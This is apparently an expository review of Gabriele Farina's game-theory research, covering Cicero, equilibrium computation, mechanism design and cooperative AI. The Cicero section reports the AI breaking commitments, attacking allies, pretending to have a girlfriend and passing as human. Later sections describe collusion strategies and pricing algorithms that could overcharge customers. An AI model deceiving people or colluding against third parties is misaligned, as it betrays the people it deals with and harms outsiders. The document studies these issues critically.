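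Bakhtin and colleagues list Farina among 19 people who worked on the algorithms, code and experiments, but do not describe his part separately. His clearest contribution is piKL, which Cicero used to predict other players and keep its self-play training close to human behavior.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In his 2026 interview with MIT News, Farina said that the team had designed Cicero not to agree to alliances against its own interest, and that it "understood whether a player was likely lying", because keeping a false promise would have gone against that player's incentives. piKL has roughly this effect, though Cicero has no separate lie detector during play. A promise makes the promised move look more likely to Cicero, and a strong incentive to break the promise makes it look less likely.

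In an example from the 2022 paper, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and withdraws its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England asks France to give up two territories in return for peace, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies in place to defend itself.

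*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, argues that other players could not trust Cicero, an issue Farina's remarks don't address. Meta had claimed that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but Park and colleagues found a game in which it made a commitment that, in their reading, it never intended to keep. They also found that it attacked allies once the alliances no longer helped it win. In one message, it pretended to have a girlfriend, which may have led a player to trust it as a fellow human.

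Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, they wrote from the account MetaAI_Official that Cicero sometimes breaks agreements because it changes its planned moves, but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

The design supports Meta's description only for the current turn. Cicero bases its messages on the move it plans at that moment, so most of what it tells others about that move is true when it sends the message. For later turns, it bases its messages on moves from the imitation model. A promise about next year therefore reflects what a human player might do, and Cicero may have no such plan. It also doesn't calculate how a broken promise will affect its relationships later in the game. Cicero can therefore make an ally an accurate offer of support in spring and attack that ally in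 fall without ever having planned a betrayal.

The players also didn't know that they were negotiating with an AI in those games. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, say they withheld this to see whether Cicero could pass as human and to compare it fairly with people. They told all participants after the games. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. The researchers also warn that similar technology could be used to manipulate people, for example to defraud them.

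Later tests showed that Cicero's success came more from its moves than from its messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games, but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC's Viterbi engineering school (*Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and hardly reacts to what others tell it. People also lied to Cicero more once they recognized it as an AI. An agent that cooperates well while it passes as human may therefore get less cooperation when people know what it is.

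*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of what moves are worth to flag proposals in Diplomacy that are likely to be deceptive. This is close to the reasoning that Farina described, but here it helps a human player judge an offer.

### Agreement within a language model

piKL can also help a language model choose between answers to a question. In *The Consensus Game* (2024), Athul Paul Jacob, Yikang Shen, Farina and Jacob Andreas start from the fact that one can ask a model for an answer or ask it whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two methods often disagree. They treat the two as players in a game. A coin toss tells the generator to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses how the coin landed, and both players win if the guess is right.

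The players could win every time with an absurd code, such as naming a wrong answer whenever the coin calls for a correct one. The solution to this convention problem is the same as in Diplomacy. Each player incurs a penalty for moving away from the model's initial beliefs, and the learning rule looks for an equilibrium near them. The resulting strategies then determine new scores for the answers. On several benchmarks, this let LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters, outperform models with 65 billion and 540 billion.

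Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The method also doesn't protect against errors that both players share, because it rewards the players for agreeing and not for being right. Both players come from one model and have the same payoff, so the game doesn't test cooperation between agents with different interests.

Jacob, Farina and Andreas applied the same idea to pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. In their model of regularized conventions, speakers and listeners look for uses of words that work well in context but stay close to the words' default meanings.

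### Policy gradients in zero-sum games

Such penalties are also useful in purely competitive games, where they pull a strategy toward randomness instead of human habits. Policy-gradient methods train a neural network to choose actions by repeatedly making successful actions a little more likely. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that does this in self-play can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. For about a decade, researchers therefore preferred methods built on game theory, including deep-learning versions of CFR.

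Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the simpler methods had merely had the wrong settings. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that had done well in earlier tests, chooses its next strategy π to maximize

expected value − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

If ρ chooses all actions with equal probability, the first penalty keeps the strategy from becoming too predictable. The second penalty limits the size of each step. Common methods such as PPO include similar components, but people usually run them with less randomness than these games need.

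The team, which included Farina, measured exploitability, the average amount that the strongest possible opponent would win against a strategy. Earlier studies had usually measured it only in small games. The researchers wrote fast programs to calculate it exactly for five games with millions of information sets, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They tested each of seven algorithms with 50 combinations of settings per game, then retested the best five combinations with new random seeds. The experiments took 7,000 training runs.

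The three generic policy-gradient methods did about equally well. None of the four specialized methods outperformed them, though two occasionally matched them. ESCHER, a CFR-based method that Farina helped develop, was uncompetitive in all five games. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the games resemble one another, that they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and that longer training or other settings might change the ranking.

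The result also has some theoretical support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that one policy-gradient method gets close to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with a penalty of this kind. The guarantee covers the best strategy found during training, not necessarily the last one.

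A separate team has since succeeded with the same approach in a much larger game, the real-time strategy game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Stratego

Stratego is a two-player war game in which each side arranges its pieces in secret. Poker programs can track how likely each possible hand is, but Stratego has about 10^33 possible starting positions, too many for any program to do the same for every arrangement. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform in 2022, but it was not superhuman.

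Farina and colleagues published their system in *Nature* in September 2026. The lead author is Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon, and the team included Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Eugene Vinitsky of New York University. All three had also worked on the policy-gradient comparison.

Two parts of the system learn together through self-play, one choosing the initial arrangement and the other choosing moves. According to lecture notes by chrisg777 (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, the first part places the pieces one square at a time and learns only from whether the arrangement wins or loses.

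During a game, the system also searches before it moves. Another network guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The system plays out short continuations from a sample of these guesses, so it never has to list every possible arrangement, and then raises the probability of choosing the moves that worked well.

The system won 15 games, drew four and lost one against the best Stratego player of all time. Training cost less than $10,000, while earlier Stratego projects had cost millions. Zewe reports that the system also beat top human players at other strategy games.

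These results are not evidence that an AI system can cooperate, because a two-player zero-sum game offers no joint gains and no reason to make or keep a promise. An agent can play such a game perfectly without knowing what a partner would expect of it. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but later came 32nd in the Diplodocus tournament.

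## Finding good equilibria, designing mechanisms and steering learners

### Optimal equilibria and collusion before 2023

In games where players can gain together, unlike Stratego, it matters which equilibrium they reach. An optimal equilibrium is the equilibrium of a given type that scores highest on a chosen objective, such as the players' total payoff. In the stag hunt, it is clearly the one where both players hunt stag, but in larger games it can be very hard to find.

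Von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008 that, in games with chance moves or more than two players, it is NP-hard to decide whether any EFCE gives the players more than a given total, so no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is known. Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) that the problem is also in NP, which means that whenever such an EFCE exists, at least one has a short description that a computer can check quickly. If the mediator instead reveals each player's whole plan at the start, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder.

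*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) recasts the search for a two-player EFCE as a zero-sum game between a mediator, who chooses the recommendations, and a deviator, who looks for a profitable way to disobey them. In their two test games, the best EFCEs had much higher total payoffs than Nash equilibria. Some of these EFCEs used sequences of moves as passcodes. A player who disobeyed got no further recommendations, so they gave a wrong or incomplete code, and the other player could punish them. The mediator has to keep each recommendation secret until the player reaches the decision it applies to, and Farina and colleagues note that cryptographic "sealed envelopes" could do this.

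The following year, Farina and Sandholm (2020) showed in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that a computer can find an optimal EFCE in polynomial time for a large class of games. These games have two players, who both see every chance move, such as a dice roll. The student and professor's game is not one of them, because only the student sees whether the student is good or bad.

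Farina also studied teams whose members agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk during play. Suppose two partners each choose heads or tails, and win if their choices match and an opponent fails to guess them. If they toss separate coins, they win a quarter of the time. If they toss one coin together before the game and both follow it, they win half the time. Two poker players colluding against a third can likewise choose their strategies jointly at random. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020) explains that no scheme beats drawing a joint plan this way before the first deal. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* lists illegal collusion in auctions and "coordinated swindling in public" among the applications. A mediator trying to help everyone in a game also uses a joint distribution over plans, so these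 tools work just as well for harmful coordination.

### From an optimal equilibrium to a zero-sum game

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, extended the contest between mediator and deviator to any number of players. Their method also covers mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction, that turn players' reports into outcomes and payments. Let μ be the mediator's strategy and d the players' strategy of obeying all advice and reporting honestly. The problem is then to choose μ to

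maximize u₀(μ, d)

subject to uᵢ(μ, xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ, d) ≤ 0 for every player i and every strategy xᵢ

Here u₀ is the objective, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and d₋ᵢ means that everyone except i obeys. The constraint rules out any gain from disobeying or lying. Considering only honest players usually excludes no achievable outcomes. If players would have distorted their reports in some other mechanism, the mediator can distort the reports for them and reach the same outcome.

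The next step is to replace the constraints with a penalty λ on whatever the players could gain by deviating, which gives the Lagrangian:

max over μ, min over λ ≥ 0 and all xᵢ, of u₀(μ, d) − λ Σᵢ [uᵢ(μ, xᵢ, d₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(μ, d)]

The prisoner's dilemma shows what λ does. Suppose the mediator wants to minimize the suspects' total years in jail. Advising both to stay silent scores −2, minus a penalty of 2λ because each could save a year by confessing. Advising both to confess scores −4 with no penalty. With λ = 0.5, advising silence scores higher, at −3, although neither suspect would follow the advice. Once λ is above 1, the mediator correctly advises both to confess.

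For any fixed λ, the formula describes a zero-sum game:

1. A coin toss decides whether there is a deviator. If there is, chance picks the player whom the deviator controls. The mediator doesn't learn any of this.
2. The original game takes place, and everyone outside the deviator's control obeys the mediator.
3. Without a deviator, the mediator scores 2u₀ plus 2λ times the players' total payoff. If the deviator controlled player i, the mediator scores −2λn times player i's payoff, where n is the number of players.

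The mediator's average score in this game equals the Lagrangian, so CFR and related algorithms can now search for the best equilibrium. With standard regret minimizers, the mediator's average strategy approaches the optimum at a rate of T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Predictive methods improve the rate to T^(−1/2), so halving the error takes only four times as many. For some algorithms, the latest strategy, not just the average, converges at a rate of T^(−1/4). Methods that find an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one, can converge at a rate close to 1/T.

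For an EFCE, a single round may also take very long to compute, since the problem is NP-hard. It is hard because the mediator's advice to one player can't draw on what another player has seen, so the mediator is modelled as forgetful. If the players report what they know and the mediator remembers it all, finding the optimum takes only polynomial time, but the players have to trust the mediator with more information.

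In some games λ has to be very large. The scores then cover such a wide range that a small relative error by the solver can outweigh real differences in the objective. CFR is still precise enough in games of moderate size. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, can handle much larger games but usually isn't precise enough, and it failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it on this version.

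They therefore also analyzed a version without λ, which had already appeared in the 2019 paper for correlated equilibria. It sets a target τ for the objective. The deviator can challenge the target, and the mediator then scores u₀ − τ, or challenge one player's obedience, and the mediator then loses whatever that player gains by deviating. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all scores lie between −2 and 2. A binary search raises the target if the mediator can avoid a loss and lowers it otherwise. Seven games narrow the target to a range of less than 0.01. Solving several games takes longer than solving one, but an imprecise solver can handle each one.

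### Tests on benchmark games and auctions

Linear programming is the standard way to find optimal equilibria. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the λ version of their learning method on 23 benchmark games, the largest with 1.4 million nodes. Each run had one hour to get within 1% of the payoff range. For EFCE, linear programming finished 14 games and the learning method finished 18. On one version of Leduc poker, linear programming took 21 minutes and the learning method took seven seconds.

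Linear programming was still sometimes faster. In one version of Battleship, it took 37 seconds to find the best certification equilibrium, in which players can prove some of what they tell the mediator, while learning took 40 seconds. The comparison slightly favors learning, because its reported times are the best among several settings, and someone with a new game wouldn't know in advance which setting was fastest.

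In the first auction experiment, two bidders with a budget of 1 each compete over two rounds, with one item sold per round. A bidder's value for each item is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, with equal probability. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With a single item and no budget limit, bidding one's true value is the best policy. Here, bidders can gain by misreporting their values, since money spent in the first round isn't available in the second.

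The algorithm found a mechanism in which bidders do best by being honest and which earns more than any of the second-price auctions it was compared with. About 8% of the time, it gives an item away, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier and so compete harder. The mediator has to be able to commit to this, because once the bids are in, a seller would rather charge for the free item, and bidders who expected that would bid differently from the start.

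The tabular method could not handle a larger auction with four rounds and values from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Deep reinforcement learning with binary search found a mechanism with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. Neural networks were also used to search for lies that would profit the bidders, and they may have missed some.

Both experiments assume that the designer knows how likely each value is. They also maximize the seller's revenue, which may be bad for the bidders. The same algorithm could maximize everyone's total payoff instead, but someone has to choose the objective first, and the algorithm can't resolve disagreements about it.

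### Paying learners to hunt stag

Learners who have settled on hunting hares won't switch just because someone has computed a better equilibrium. In a companion paper, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, studied how a mediator could lead them there with small payments. If each player moves once and all move at the same time, the mediator pays a player

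- α + 1 for the target action if someone else fails to play theirs
- α for the target action if everyone plays theirs
- nothing for any other action

The 1 compensates a player for other players' deviations, and α is a small bonus. In the stag hunt, Anna now gets 1 + α from Stag whatever Bruno does. The 1 comes from the stag if he joins her and from the mediator if he doesn't. Hare still earns 0.75, so Stag is now dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Once both hunt stag, the mediator pays each of them only α.

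With α = 0.03, the outcome changes for the two regret-matching learners who began with a coin toss and then hunted hares forever. Stag would earn 1.03 in the first round and Hare 0.75, so each player's regret is 0.14 for Stag and −0.14 for Hare, and both hunt stag from the second round on.

If each of n players has regret of at most R after T rounds, and the mediator sets α to √ε, where ε = 4nR/T, the average payment to each player is at most 2√ε. With two players, regret of √T and 10⁸ rounds, this limit is about 0.057. The same bound limits how far the players' behavior can be from the target, so here they fail to hunt stag together in at most about 3% of rounds. Moving from hares to stags is worth 0.25 per round to each hunter. By this formula, the average payment is sure to be smaller than that gain only if the game lasts more than about 260,000 rounds.

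The average payment shrinks to zero as T grows, but the total keeps growing. A fixed total budget would be enough for the coin-tossing hunters, who needed only one push, but it isn't enough in general. Zhang and colleagues show this by constructing a pair of players who stay in a bad equilibrium whenever the payments leave it stable. If the payments make it unstable, the players take the money until the budget runs out and then return to the bad equilibrium. They incur only a limited amount of regret by doing this, so their average regret still goes to zero.

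The payment rule uses only the target and the range of possible payoffs, but the mediator has to know that the target is an equilibrium. If the mediator used this rule to try to keep two prisoners silent, each would receive only α for joint silence and could still get a year less in prison by confessing.

### Hidden strategies and the need for advice

In a game tree, the mediator may see only the moves that the players actually make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the tree. A larger stag hunt shows why this is a problem. There are n players, and chance either picks one of them to hunt alone or sends out the whole group, with all n + 1 possibilities equally likely. A lone hunter earns 1/2 for choosing Hare and nothing for choosing Stag. In the group, the players choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose Stag, each earns 1, but as soon as one chooses Hare, the hunt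 ends and everyone earns nothing. Players never know which situation they are in.

When everyone hunts hare, the mediator could pay lone players for hunting stag, but it would have to keep paying them after the whole group had switched. Its only other option is to pay a player who happens to start a group hunt and chooses Stag, but is not joined by the next player. This is so rare that the payment would have to exceed n/2, in a game where no payoff is above 1. Any fixed limit on a single payment is therefore too low for a large enough group.

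Steering is still possible, but slower, if the largest payment can grow with the length of the game. The average payment and the distance from the target shrink as T^(−1/8), compared with T^(−1/4) when the mediator sees full strategies. With regret of √T and 10⁸ rounds, the theorem's conditions hold only for game trees with at most six endpoints. Steering worked much better in experiments than the theory guarantees. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tested, payments of at most 8 brought CFR+ learners exactly to the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

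Payments alone can't lead players to every equilibrium. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they choose the same action and lose 1 each if they don't, while a third player loses 10 whenever the first two match. In the best Nash equilibrium, the first two choose at random, and the total payoff averages −5. If they always match, the total is −8. But matching is also an equilibrium for the pair, and small payments can't stop them from ending up there. The mediator also needs to give advice. It can make the random choices itself and pay the players to follow its recommendations. Following them is a single strategy that doesn't require the players to randomize. With advice, a mediator can steer players to any EFCE.

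If the mediator sees full strategies, it can also work out the best equilibrium while it steers, at a rate of T^(−1/6). Nobody had solved this problem for game trees in which the mediator sees only the realized moves.

All these guarantees require players' average regret to vanish. Many learning algorithms meet this condition, but an agent that plans ahead may accept regret now to influence how others behave later. The pricing algorithms in Calvano's experiment seem to be an example, since either firm could have earned more against its rival's past prices by undercutting them. The steering experiments used CFR+ learners, so they don't show how language-model agents would respond to such payments.

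### Two research agendas for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls for progress in understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions, which include mediators and mechanisms. It also proposes that people decide what an institution has to achieve and leave the design to an AI system. The auction experiments do this on a small scale, with revenue as the goal.

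Dafoe and colleagues suggest that when no party is trustworthy enough to mediate, smart contracts, cryptography and trusted hardware could make commitments binding without a central authority. These tools could hold a mediator to its announced rules, but the mediator would still need another way to learn what the players want.

According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the agenda led to a $15 million foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures fund the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon, which Vincent Conitzer runs. Conitzer co-wrote both 2023 papers with Farina, and both acknowledge this funding. In his December 2023 talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described the lab's main interest as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

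*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of such a tragedy. Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality, or plus 2 if the two are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then has a reason to go lower still, and this continues until both reach 0. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. Typical no-regret learners end up there, even though both agents, like their users, care mostly about quality.

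Computing an optimal equilibrium doesn't help here, because there isn't a better one to find, with or without a mediator's advice. Vanishing payments don't help either, because holding both agents at quality 7 would require paying each of them at least 1 in every round, forever. That might be worth it, since each agent's own payoff rises from 2 to 9, but it permanently changes the game.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider changes that only software agents could easily make. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players could submit programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. This requires no mediator or payments, but each side has to show its code and be sure that the other runs the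 code it shows.

Better cooperation among agents can also hurt people outside the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that firms' pricing algorithms ought to compete. A mediator that maximized the total payoff of two such firms would help them overcharge their customers, unless its objective also included the customers' losses.
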